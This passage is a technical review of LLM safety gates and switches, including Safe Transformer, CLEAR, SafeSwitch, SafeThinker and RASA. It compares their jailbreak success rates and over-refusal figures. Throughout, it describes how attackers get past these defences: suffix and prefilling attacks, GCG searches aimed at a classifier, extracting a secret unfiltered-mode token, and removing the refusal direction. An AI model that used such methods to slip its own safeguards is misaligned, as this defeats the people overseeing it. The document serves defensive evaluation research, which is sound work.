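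One template states the request plainly. The chain-of-thought template adds a stock phrase to elicit step-by-step reasoning, and the suffix template adds other fixed text after the request. The chain-of-utterances template presents a scripted conversation and has the model write the next line. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned baseline | Safe Transformer, last token | Safe Transformer, average |
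|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, plain | 33.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| AdversarialQA, chain of thought | 35.6 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| AdversarialQA, chain of utterances | 10.8 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdversarialQA, suffix | 29.6 | 5.8 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| DangerousQA, mean of four templates | 17.0 | 14.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CatQA, mean of four templates | 28.09 | 25.46 | 0.18 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all twelve tests | 24.13 | 16.59 | 2.19 | 2.15 |

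The abstract describes the attack success rate as "near-zero". That fits the eight tests on DangerousQA and CatQA, where the rate was between 0% and 0.7%, but not the suffix test on AdversarialQA, where Safe Transformer gave harmful answers to 93 or 102 of the 500 prompts, depending on how it computed the bit. The fine-tuned baseline, which has no safety bit, gave them to 29. The suffix test accounted for 102 of the 132 attacks that succeeded against the last-token version across the whole benchmark.

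The suffix must often have caused the encoder to misclassify harmful prompts as safe. The model refuses almost everything when the bit is 0, so nearly all of the 102 prompts must have received a 1. The true number of misclassified prompts is probably much higher, because the original model also refuses or fails to answer many harmful requests, and gave harmful answers to only 29.6% of these prompts. If Safe Transformer with s = 1 behaves the same way, and the encoder's errors are unrelated to which requests the model would answer, then the encoder classified about 20.4/29.6, or 69%, of the prompts as safe. The same estimate for the plain template is 8%.

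Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the large difference between AdversarialQA and the encoder's training data, and to the extra tokens, which they say shift the safety logit. They describe the set's prompts as adversarially crafted and indirectly phrased. But *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), which introduced CatQA, traces AdversarialQA to the list of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues used in their 2023 work on GCG. The examples in the Safe Transformer paper are direct commands, such as one to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities.

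Grammar may be part of the problem. The examples from DangerousQA and CatQA are nearly all questions, while those from AdversarialQA are commands to write, give or explain something. Every safe prompt in the encoder's training came from Alpaca-GPT4, where many prompts are also commands. If the encoder learned that commands tend to be safe, a harmful command would start closer to the threshold than a harmful question, and a suffix could more easily push it across. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to write the same requests in both forms and compare the results.

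Two of the templates were also rather weak attacks on this model. Bhardwaj and Poria report that the chain-of-utterances template succeeded on about 65% of harmful questions with GPT-4 and 73% with ChatGPT in 2023. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the success rate compared with asking directly, from 33.2% to 10.8% on AdversarialQA and from 34.9% to 11.1% on CatQA. The suffix lowered the original model's rate on all three sets. A one-billion-parameter model may fail to follow a long script, or Meta may have trained it on a template that had been public for a year. In either case, stopping an attack that already did worse than asking directly is weaker evidence that a defence works.

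### A baseline without refusals

According to the abstract, Safe Transformer also outperforms safety fine-tuning baselines. The only fine-tuned model in the attack results was trained on the 9,000 helpful answers and no refusals. This is a sensible check on whether ordinary fine-tuning on that data explains the improvement, but it isn't safety fine-tuning. Safe Transformer was also trained on 18,000 prompts labelled as unsafe that were not in the baseline's training data.

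Helpful-only fine-tuning can easily make a model less safe. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the CatQA questions before fine-tuning on an English Alpaca dataset and 33% to 34% afterward. Feng and colleagues' baseline instead fell from 28.1% to 25.5% on CatQA, and they don't investigate why. Conventional training alone could also produce a very low score on the plain questions, as Llama 2 did with its original 2.2%, though that model was larger than theirs and, as XSTest showed, refused far too much.

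A fairer baseline would fine-tune the same small model to refuse the unsafe prompts from the first stage. Another fairer baseline would use the encoder as an ordinary filter and print a stock refusal whenever the bit was 0. Since the upper layers learned to refuse with one of twelve stock sentences, the filter might give almost identical results, as it did for Bosco and Srinivasan's gate. Feng and colleagues cite SafeSwitch, an earlier design that switches on a refusal component, but the attack results for Safe Transformer also omit it.

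### Killing Python processes, and arithmetic

Safe Transformer refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. In automatic mode, where the encoder sets the safety bit, it answered about 82 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 237 for the original model. It refused about two thirds of the prompts, more than Llama 2 did with its original system prompt.

Feng and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to surface patterns, such as the word "kill". They point out that XSTest is deliberately hard, and the rate on everyday requests is surely much lower, given how well the encoder recognised held-out Alpaca prompts. But those prompts contain few borderline cases to learn from, and an encoder can classify recipes and bomb-making requests perfectly without learning to distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person.

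The over-refusal makes the low attack success rate much less impressive. The paper reports both rates only at the threshold z₀ = 0, so readers can't tell whether any threshold would keep both acceptably low.

General ability also fell. Accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 70.7% on ARC-Easy (school science questions), from 44.8% to 40.3% on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). On GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), it went from 36.1% to 24.0%, a drop of a third. The caption for these scores gives the setting as s = 1. If the designers held the bit at 1 throughout, the scores don't reflect any refusals the encoder would have made.

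Feng and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to training data without mathematics and to a bottleneck that may discard intermediate steps of reasoning. They expect more varied data to help. The fine-tuned baseline, which learned from the same helpful answers, scored 33.6%, so the lack of mathematics in the data lowered an ordinary model's score by at most 2.5 points. Most of the loss seems to come from the added components, or from training them on so few examples. More data might fix this, but developers of current models would probably be reluctant to adopt a design that permanently weakened multi-step reasoning.

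### What an informed attacker could do

None of the 5,000 prompts was written or optimised against the encoder. Zero successes in 200 DangerousQA prompts would normally put the true success rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to similar questions in the same template, not to an attacker who chooses the wording after studying the system.

An adaptive attacker could start with the published suffix and keep it whenever it works, so the attack should succeed on at least 20.4% of the AdversarialQA requests against the last-token version. With white-box access, the attacker could also follow the gradient of z₀. Little protection remains once the bit s is 1. At that setting, the model failed to refuse 122 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, none of which contained a jailbreak.

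The encoder adds no randomness when it sets the bit, so the same prompt always produces the same bit. An attacker therefore can't flip the bit by resending a prompt unchanged, a tactic that eventually broke Llama 2 on many requests. Small changes to the prompt could still work, because each altered copy gets a new logit, which may cross zero. An attacker with black-box access could probably tell when a copy had crossed, because a stock refusal looks different from the original model's own refusals.

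Anyone who controls the running model can override the safety bit by setting s to 1, a risk that Feng and colleagues consider acceptable for research. Their view has some merit, because developers who fine-tune an ordinary open-weight model can also destroy its safety training, sometimes by accident, as the Alpaca results for Llama 2 show. But fine-tuning takes more work than changing one number.

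A separate switch can also help the people running the system. They can log the bit for every refusal, see that the encoder caused the mistake with the Python question, and let a trusted user override the bit. They could probably also replace the encoder without retraining the upper layers, since those layers learned from bits that the designers set by label. In an ordinary chat model, they can't identify the part that caused a bad refusal or replace it.

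Feng and colleagues note that they tested only one small model and don't know how the method scales. A larger model's hidden states might distinguish the two meanings of "kill" more clearly, which would make them easier for the encoder to separate. No independent replication of Safe Transformer, or attack on it, appears to have been published by early December 2026. The evidence for it therefore consists of the designers' own tests with fixed prompts, in which only one template caused trouble, though the trouble was considerable.

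### Safety signals among the tokens

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, add a special classification token to the start of the input and train the model to label the conversation benign or malicious at that position. The answer's tokens can attend to this token, but its influence on them is often subtle, so the software also inserts the opening of a refusal when the label is malicious, and the model continues from there.

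Unlike Safe Transformer, this system keeps checking while it writes. If the label changes from benign to malicious and stays that way for a few checks, the software inserts the refusal. This helps against prefilling, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. Prefilling succeeded on 39.6% of AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat and on 0.4% with the modified Llama 2. Checking often at first and progressively less often later kept the overhead below 0.2 extra tokens per generated token.

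Li and Kim also ran optimised attacks, which Feng and colleagues did not. Against a modified version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the success rate of GCG fell from 66% to 0%, and that of AutoDAN, another automated search, fell from 76.5% to 2.9%. A published attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction still worked 10% of the time, down from 82%. These attacks are much better tests than fixed templates. The modified model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

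GCG's 0% success rate is still weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the reported results don't include a version of the attack that also targets the classifier. Li and Kim argue that repeated classification breaks the fixed signal GCG's search relies on, which explains why the standard attack fails. An attacker who knew about the classifier would add its score to the objective and search for a string that produces both the compliant opening and a benign label.

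Detecting a harmful answer may not require a new token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's hidden state there. Deep into a harmful answer, the hidden state at the marker was easy to distinguish from that of harmless text, but the hidden state at the last word the model had written was not. The marker is therefore a better place to check for harm, though the defense still needs a mechanism that acts on the result.

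Control tokens, by contrast, set the model's behavior without classifying the prompt. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to respond to three secret strings in the system prompt. One string is for safe and constructive answers, one is for refusals, and one is for unfiltered answers that the developer can use in red-teaming. The server adds the string, so users never see it. A separate moderation system could choose the refusal string when it flags a prompt.

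The training uses the same technique as Safe Transformer's second stage. Each safety-related prompt appears with three different answers, one for each string, so the model can't determine which answer to give from the prompt alone. The training needs no new layers or special loss. But the strings controlled the answers less exactly than the safety bit did. Across five English test sets, the refusal string produced refusals 88.6% of the time, and the unfiltered string produced unsafe answers 67.8% of the time. Part of the shortfall is harmless because the test sets include safe prompts, which may have no unsafe answer.

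In the constructive mode, 0.6% of answers were unsafe on average, and 3% were unsafe on a fixed set of English jailbreaks. Si and colleagues judged the answers with a classifier they had built, which agreed with their manual labels on 97.5% of 2,540 answers. These tests again used static attacks. The results also reflect the model's training more than the token, since in this mode the model has to recognise a harmful request by itself.

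Si and colleagues also tested the model without the correct token. They gave 2 points for a safe and constructive answer, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer, and reported the total as a percentage of the maximum. A version trained on both English and Chinese policies scored 97.5% in English with the correct token, 94.0% with no system prompt and 90.8% with a random token. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3%. These scores can't be converted into attack success rates, because a drop of 6.6 points could mean that 6.6% of answers changed from constructive to unsafe, or that 13.2% changed from constructive to refusals and none became unsafe.

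Trying a random string is a very weak test of a secret one, because the serious risk is that someone learns the real string for the unfiltered mode, either by persuading the model to repeat its system prompt or through a leak at the company. Si and colleagues rely on the usual protections for system prompts and don't report an attempt to extract the string. On their HarmBench prompts, the unfiltered mode produced unsafe answers 87% of the time. A user who had the string might need only to type it. In Safe Transformer, no text sets the bit directly, so an attacker still has to get a prompt past the encoder.

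## Fixed-prompt tests of gates that switch on a safety component

Safe Transformer retrains its upper layers to follow the safety bit. *CLEAR* instead freezes the original weights and uses a gate to set the strength of a safety adapter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *CLEAR* reduced harmful answers to HarmBench requests from 32.25% to 0.50%. An always-on adapter reduced them to 0.00%, so the argument for the gate depends on how much of the original model's ability it preserves.

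### From the prompt to the adapter's strength

The gated model processes each prompt twice. During the first pass the adapter is off, and the software combines the prompt's hidden states from three middle and later layers into one vector. A two-layer network converts this vector into g, a number between 0 and 1. During the second pass, and for the whole answer, each adapted matrix computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h,

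where h is the vector that enters the matrix and h′ is the result. The designers adapt only the matrices that produce queries and values in the attention blocks.

Suppose W turns a token's vector into (2, 1) and ΔW turns the same vector into (−3, 1). With g = 0.1, the result is (1.7, 1.1), which is close to the original. With g = 0.9, it is (−0.7, 1.9), so the first entry changes sign. The gate has no threshold, so a harmless prompt with g = 0.1 still gets a tenth of the correction at every adapted matrix. Later layers can amplify or cancel a small change, so a tenth of the correction doesn't make the model a tenth as likely to refuse.

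For Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, the gate has 664,129 parameters. Llama Guard 3, a stand-alone filter from Meta, has 8 billion.

### Training the gate and the adapter

The training data consists of 261,559 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. About half are harmful requests, some plain and some disguised. The harmless half includes some prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous.

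The gate loss is the same kind of classification loss used to train Safe Transformer's encoder, with g as the predicted probability of harm. Disguised requests and harmless lookalikes get a larger weight. Before weighting, the loss for a harmful prompt is 0.11 if g is 0.9 and 2.30 if g is 0.1.

A pairwise margin loss then compares each harmful prompt in a training batch with each harmless one:

max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless)).

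In one experiment, the margin m is 0.7. If a harmful prompt scores 0.9 and a harmless one 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and the loss is zero. If they score 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would classify both pairs correctly, but a gate that scales the correction by the score would apply only 60% of it to the second harmful prompt and 30% to the second harmless one. The training also gives more weight to pairs with the smallest gaps and to those in which the harmless prompt outscores the harmful one by the most.

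The adapter is trained only on harmful prompts, each paired with a safe answer such as a refusal, a redirection or general safety advice. Its loss is the usual next-word prediction loss on that answer, plus a penalty on large corrections. Without harmless prompts, this training does little to teach the adapter when not to intervene, so the gate has to prevent over-refusal.

The margin loss seems to help. When the designers trained Gemma's gate with the classification loss alone, HarmBench ASR rose from 0.00% to 3.25%, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9.6% to 14.4%.

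### What the gate preserves

The table compares the gated adapter with two always-on methods: fine-tuning all the weights and a LoRA adapter of the same size. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | HarmBench ASR | Refusals, unsafe XSTest | Refusals, safe XSTest | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 2.00 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
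| Llama-3-8B, always-on adapter | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, gated adapter | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 9.50 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B, always-on adapter | 1.00 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gated adapter | 0.00 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

On Llama, the gate preserved most of the model's arithmetic ability. The gated adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 1.6 points, compared with more than 8 for always-on tuning. But the gated model had the lowest MMLU score of the four, which would be surprising if the gate stayed near zero on exam questions. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, so the gate may classify some of its questions as dangerous.

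The gate performed less well on Gemma. It prevented less than half of the GSM8K loss caused by the always-on adapter. Over-refusal doubled from 4.8% to 9.6% with the gate, compared with 4.4% with the always-on adapter. Over-refusal may also vary a lot between training runs, since a Gemma gate that appears to be the same one refused 14.4% of the safe prompts in a separate comparison of gate designs.

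The comparison doesn't fully isolate the gate's effect, because the always-on methods were also trained on WildJailbreak's answers to harmless prompts, while the gated adapter was not. That extra training may explain some of their drop on GSM8K. The cleanest test would be to fix g at 1 in the gated model and measure it again.

*CLEAR* uses an easy attack test. It sends each HarmBench behaviour to the model once, with greedy decoding and no jailbreak, and HarmBench's classifier judges the answer. On 400 text behaviours, the gated adapter reduced Llama's harmful answers from 129 to 2. With the adapter always on, there were none, but a difference of two answers in 400 could easily be chance.

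A low score on this test also doesn't guarantee refusals on others. Adding the gated adapter to a model from the older Alpaca family cut HarmBench ASR from 22.5% to 0.5%, yet the model refused only 46% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts an XSTest answer as a refusal only if it opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". An adapter that has learned to redirect people or offer safety advice would often be scored as not refusing. This might also explain why Llama's always-on adapter refused fewer unsafe XSTest prompts than the original model.

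### Results across model sizes

The designers repeated the test on four Qwen2.5 models. In the last two columns, AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher gate score g than a random harmless one, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

| Model | ASR, original (%) | ASR, gated (%) | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, gated (%) | AUC | Gap in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
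| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.50 | 0.25 | 31.46 | 32.60 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.25 | 0.25 | 51.40 | 51.71 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.50 | 0.25 | 63.23 | 62.85 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.00 | 2.00 | 82.18 | 82.18 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

*CLEAR* attributes the good results to gate scores that separate harmful from harmless prompts better as models grow. The AUC rises with model size, but the model with the highest AUC also has the highest ASR. In the three smaller models, harmful and harmless prompts got almost the same adapter strength on average, and ASR still fell to 0.25%. If the gate figures come from borderline prompts like those in XSTest, the small gap is less surprising. Otherwise, the adapter in these models seems to work even when the gate hardly distinguishes the prompts, and without hurting arithmetic. Results for an always-on adapter on Qwen would help settle this, but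 the table has none.

Over-refusal rose from 16.4% to 20.8% on the 3B model and from 4.0% to 6.4% on the 7B model. The 1.5B model refused nearly half of the safe prompts with or without the gate.

### SafeSwitch and the first three tokens

SafeSwitch applies its correction at the end of the model. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a "refusal head", T_R, that can be added to the matrix T, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. When the detector flags a request, the model uses T + T_R instead of T, which makes refusals and explanations more likely. The hidden states already computed remain valid, so, unlike with *CLEAR*, the software doesn't have to process the prompt again.

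The detector has two probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two probabilities and switches on the refusal head if the product is above 0.5. If a request is 95% likely to be harmful but the model is only 30% likely to comply, the product is 0.285 and the head stays off, since the model would probably refuse anyway. If the model is 80% likely to comply with the same request, the product is 0.76 and the head switches on.

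SafeSwitch estimates harm from the prompt because its probe for harmful requests works best at the end of the prompt. It estimates compliance after three tokens of the answer because its compliance probe works better once the model has started to answer. Together, the two probes reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Han and colleagues compared SafeSwitch with the same refusal head left permanently on. This comparison isolates the gate's contribution better than the baselines for *CLEAR* do. The harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harm, and the harmless ones came from a set of requests that models tend to mistake for harmful. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models answered.

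| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, always on | Harmful, SafeSwitch | Harmless, original | Harmless, always on | Harmless, SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

The always-on head was safer on every model, but it made Ministral nearly useless on the harmless requests. SafeSwitch restored much of the ability to answer them but allowed a few more harmful answers. Models with SafeSwitch still over-refused considerably, answering 9 to 23.5 points fewer harmless requests than the original models. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, hardly changed.

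The safety figures are probably optimistic, because Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on instructions from both of the study's safety benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. When they trained Llama's head on TrustLLM alone, the model answered 29.6% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests, rather than 6.6%. That is still half the model's original rate, so some of the effect carried over to unfamiliar requests.

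The probes often missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones, and harmful requests on topics the probes did not classify as sensitive, such as promoting a religion. An attacker needs no knowledge of the probes to hide a request among harmless ones, and so might do it by accident.

SafeSwitch also raised the share of Llama's refusals that gave reasons or constructive suggestions from 33% to 70%. A canned refusal triggered by the same probes would stop the harmful answer but couldn't explain what was wrong with the particular request. Changing the model's output therefore has an advantage, even if it adds no security.

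### Deciding once or checking again

*CLEAR* fixes g before the answer begins, and SafeSwitch, as tested, decides after three tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* shows why it can help to keep checking as the answer continues. The paper fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, then used the openings of those answers to prefill other models' responses. With a 25-token opening, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models. With 100 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time.

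Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal. Once a harmful answer has begun, the most likely next words continue it. This is especially serious for services that let users write the start of the answer, but a jailbreak that gets the model to write a few compliant words can have the same effect.

*Any-Depth Alignment* describes two ways to check an answer in progress. The simpler one needs no training. Every 100 tokens, for example, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and gives the user the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy. This check restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens.

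The other version runs a linear probe on the hidden state at the inserted marker and stops the answer if the probe flags it. This version is a filter, but a gate could use the same signal. With a 500-token harmful opening, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests on its own and 100% with the probe. Across four standard jailbreak attacks, including GCG, the probe cut the average success rate on this model from over 50% to 2%. The description of these attacks mentions no attempt to keep the probe's score low.

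Checking an answer repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. A 1,000-token answer checked every 25 tokens gets 40 checks. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless answers would stop early. The measured rates were much lower, at 0.4% on XSTest and at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks with Gemma. These rates include only the probe's false alarms. Gemma itself refused 14% of the safe XSTest prompts, which the probe does not prevent.

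Each check by the probe takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length. A separate 8-billion-parameter filter took nearly half a second on an answer of 10,000 tokens. But any system that checks an answer as the model writes it may show the user some harmful text before it acts.

It's less clear how much a gate loses by looking only at the prompt. In the two-dimensional plots of hidden states in *Any-Depth Alignment*, harmful and harmless conversations are mixed together at the end of the prompt. But such plots can hide differences that a trained classifier would find, and the gate in *CLEAR* did separate most prompts on the larger models. A gate that looks only at the prompt is also unaffected by a harmful opening in the answer. If it scores the request correctly, it's still unclear whether the adapter is strong enough to stop the model from continuing the harmful answer.

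*SafeRI* (2026), a design for models that process images and text, combines a gated LoRA adapter with a decision at every token. Its formula is essentially the one in *CLEAR*, with g replaced by g_t, which is either 0 or 1. When the detector classifies the current state as risky, the adapter turns on for the next token and stays on for a fixed window of steps. Bosco and Srinivasan avoided repeated decisions because their gate would have kept firing after a flagged prompt. A fixed window might limit this problem, though the detector could still fire again when the window ends. If the gate never opens, the output is identical to the frozen model's. This isn't true of a gate whose scores are only close to zero.

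### Gates that bring in a second network

Some designs switch to another network instead of adjusting the original one. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, run small networks alongside a frozen model. These networks use the hidden states that the model has already computed. One classifies the prompt, and another produces its own scores for the next token. The system mixes the two sets of scores:

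z = λz_base + (1 − λ)z_safety.

If the classifier labels a prompt safe, λ is 1 and the original model writes the answer. In the main tests, λ is 0 for unsafe prompts, so the safety network supplies all the scores.

The tests used Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. Its score on StrongREJECT, where higher means more harmful help, fell from 0.58 to 0.04 with either a conventional always-on adapter or the gated safety network. The gated version kept more general ability. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the original model scored 7.07, the gated version 6.89 and the always-on adapter 6.37. The original model's MMLU score of 51.2% fell to 48.7% with the gate and to 46.0% with the always-on adapter.

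The gate made it possible to use a safety network that wrote too poorly for general use. When Krishna and colleagues left the network on for every prompt and gave it most of the weight, conversation quality dropped sharply. Poor writing matters less on harmful prompts, because a refusal takes little writing skill. But StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so poor writing may account for some of the apparent safety.

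*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier on the last layer's hidden states to choose one of three routes for each prompt. Clearly harmful prompts get a prewritten refusal. Prompts that look harmless go to a copy of the model fine-tuned to refuse even after a harmful opening. For uncertain prompts, the original model and the fine-tuned copy generate the answer together, and the copy takes over whenever their predictions differ too much.

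On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full system reduced the success rate of four of five jailbreak methods to 0% and that of the fifth to 0.2%. Fang and colleagues also tested versions without the gate, in which every prompt took the same route. The table shows attack success rates in percent for a 10-token harmful opening and for the layered-fiction attack.

| Version | Harmful opening | Layered fiction |
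|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5 | 23.0 |
| Hardened copy for every prompt | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Joint generation for every prompt | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Full system with gate | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Against harmful openings, the gated system was less safe than the hardened copy alone. The classifier scored many of these attacks as harmless or uncertain, and the joint route stopped fewer of them than the copy did. When the designers instead used the original model for prompts that looked harmless, the attack success rate rose to 38%, because the hardened copy was no longer stopping attacks that the gate misjudged. A designer who expects a detector to fail can likewise keep a hardened model involved even when a prompt looks harmless. This takes extra memory and gives up some of the benefit of leaving the original model unchanged.

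### Models that already have gates

Mixture-of-experts models use gates to save computation. Their layers have several feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of the usual one, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. OLMoE, an open model with 16 layers, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. This design also means that safety training can easily reduce harmful answers by changing which experts the router selects, without changing the experts that produce those answers.

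Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that ordinary safety fine-tuning can teach the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, instead of fixing the experts that helped with harmful requests. The loss falls, but any attack that reaches those harmful experts can still use them.

To test this, they recorded which experts the original OLMoE selected while processing jailbreak prompts. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts for those prompts and let it answer normally. They ran the same test on RASA, the method they propose as an alternative. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers to three kinds of jailbreak.

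| Attack | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Layered fiction | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

The fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 points when it had to use the original routes, so much of its safety depended on the new ones. It was still safer than the original model, which means that training had also changed some of the experts' behaviour. The comparison with RASA is harder to interpret because RASA changes the routes much less, so forcing it back to the original ones disturbs it less. In a fully fine-tuned model, the experts and the router adjust to each other, and restoring only the old routes may break combinations that would otherwise work.

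RASA trains the experts and the router in turn. It starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful intent, one that the model refuses and one jailbreak version that succeeds. For each expert, the software computes

Δ = (share of jailbreaks that activate it) − (share of refused prompts that activate it).

If an expert is active for 30% of the jailbreaks and 12% of the refused prompts, its Δ is 0.18. The experts with the highest values, about 10% to 15% of each layer, then train on refusals while the router stays frozen. Since the router can't send the prompts elsewhere, only changes to these experts can lower the loss. Next, the experts stay frozen while the router learns to route the jailbreaks like the refused versions. The procedure runs for three rounds.

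There is good evidence that the selected experts matter. When Liang and colleagues restored these experts' original weights in the repaired OLMoE, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. Moving the repaired experts into the original model raised its share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%.

However, training on random experts worked about as well on the attack used in training. Liang and colleagues take this as further evidence of the shortcut and note that random selection increased over-refusal by 22 to 72 percentage points compared with RASA. The result also means that a high score on the training attack is weak evidence that a method has repaired the right experts.

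Training with RASA on a single attack often failed to protect against others. After training on persuasive rewrites, Qwen3-30B, a larger mixture-of-experts model, gave harmless answers to all prompts of that type, but to none of those with garbled characters and only 6% of those with layered fiction. After training on all three attacks, it gave harmless answers to 100% of each type. On OLMoE, training on the mix of attacks also protected against a separate set of harmful requests, with 87% to 99% of answers harmless, though the attack methods were the same.

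Mixed training raised Qwen3's over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to 24%. With full fine-tuning, over-refusal was 50% to 97%, and general ability also suffered. Full fine-tuning transferred better to unfamiliar attacks, but that may be largely because it led to refusing almost everything.

Multi-turn attacks were harder to defend against than single prompts. When an automated attacker planned and adapted over several turns, none of the original OLMoE's answers were harmless. RASA raised the share of harmless answers to 20%, and a version trained on such conversations reached 45% to 55%.

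Liang and colleagues also ran one attack designed to defeat RASA. Using OLMoE's weights, they ran a GCG-style search for a suffix that would produce a harmful answer while avoiding the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% against the fully fine-tuned one and 12% against RASA. This is better evidence than results on a fixed set of prompts, but it covers only one attack on one small model. Avoiding the repaired experts may not be the best strategy, because it restricts the search, and a suffix that produces a harmful answer through those experts would serve the attacker just as well.

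## Adaptive tests of gates triggered by a harm detector

When a gate's detector misses a share m of attacks, the overall attack success rate is

ASR = m·a₀ + (1 − m)·a₁,

where a₀ is the success rate when the gate stays off and a₁ is the success rate when it fires.

Suppose a₀ is 80% and a₁ is 1%. If the detector misses 5% of attacks, the ASR is about 5%. If an attacker finds wording that raises the miss rate to 60%, the ASR rises to about 48%. A stronger refusal component would then hardly help, because even a perfect one (a₁ = 0) would leave the ASR at 48%.

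A test with fixed prompts measures m only for those prompts, and an adaptive attacker tries to raise m. Raising m may lower a₀, because fooling the detector can conflict with getting a harmful answer. Measuring the net effect requires an attack on the complete system.

### The refusal direction

The gate that Bosco and Srinivasan published in September 2026 amplifies a refusal direction whenever a linear probe flags the prompt. To find the direction, they average a model's internal vectors over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

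u = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

Dividing by the length of the difference gives u a length of 1. To amplify the direction, the software adds αu to the vectors at several layers. If u is (1, 0) and α is 4, the vector (0.5, 2) becomes (4.5, 2).

Removing the direction means deleting the part of each vector that points along u, so (0.5, 2) becomes (0, 2). In Falcon-Mamba-7B, this raised the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports sharp increases in four other models.

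Coalson and Hong also measured how strongly the refusal direction was present while models processed jailbreaks. All six attacks they tried weakened it, by up to 83%. Jailbreaks may therefore work partly by using wording to weaken the direction, which researchers can also do by editing the model's vectors. Amplifying the direction is an attempt to reverse this weakening.

### One gate, four kinds of model

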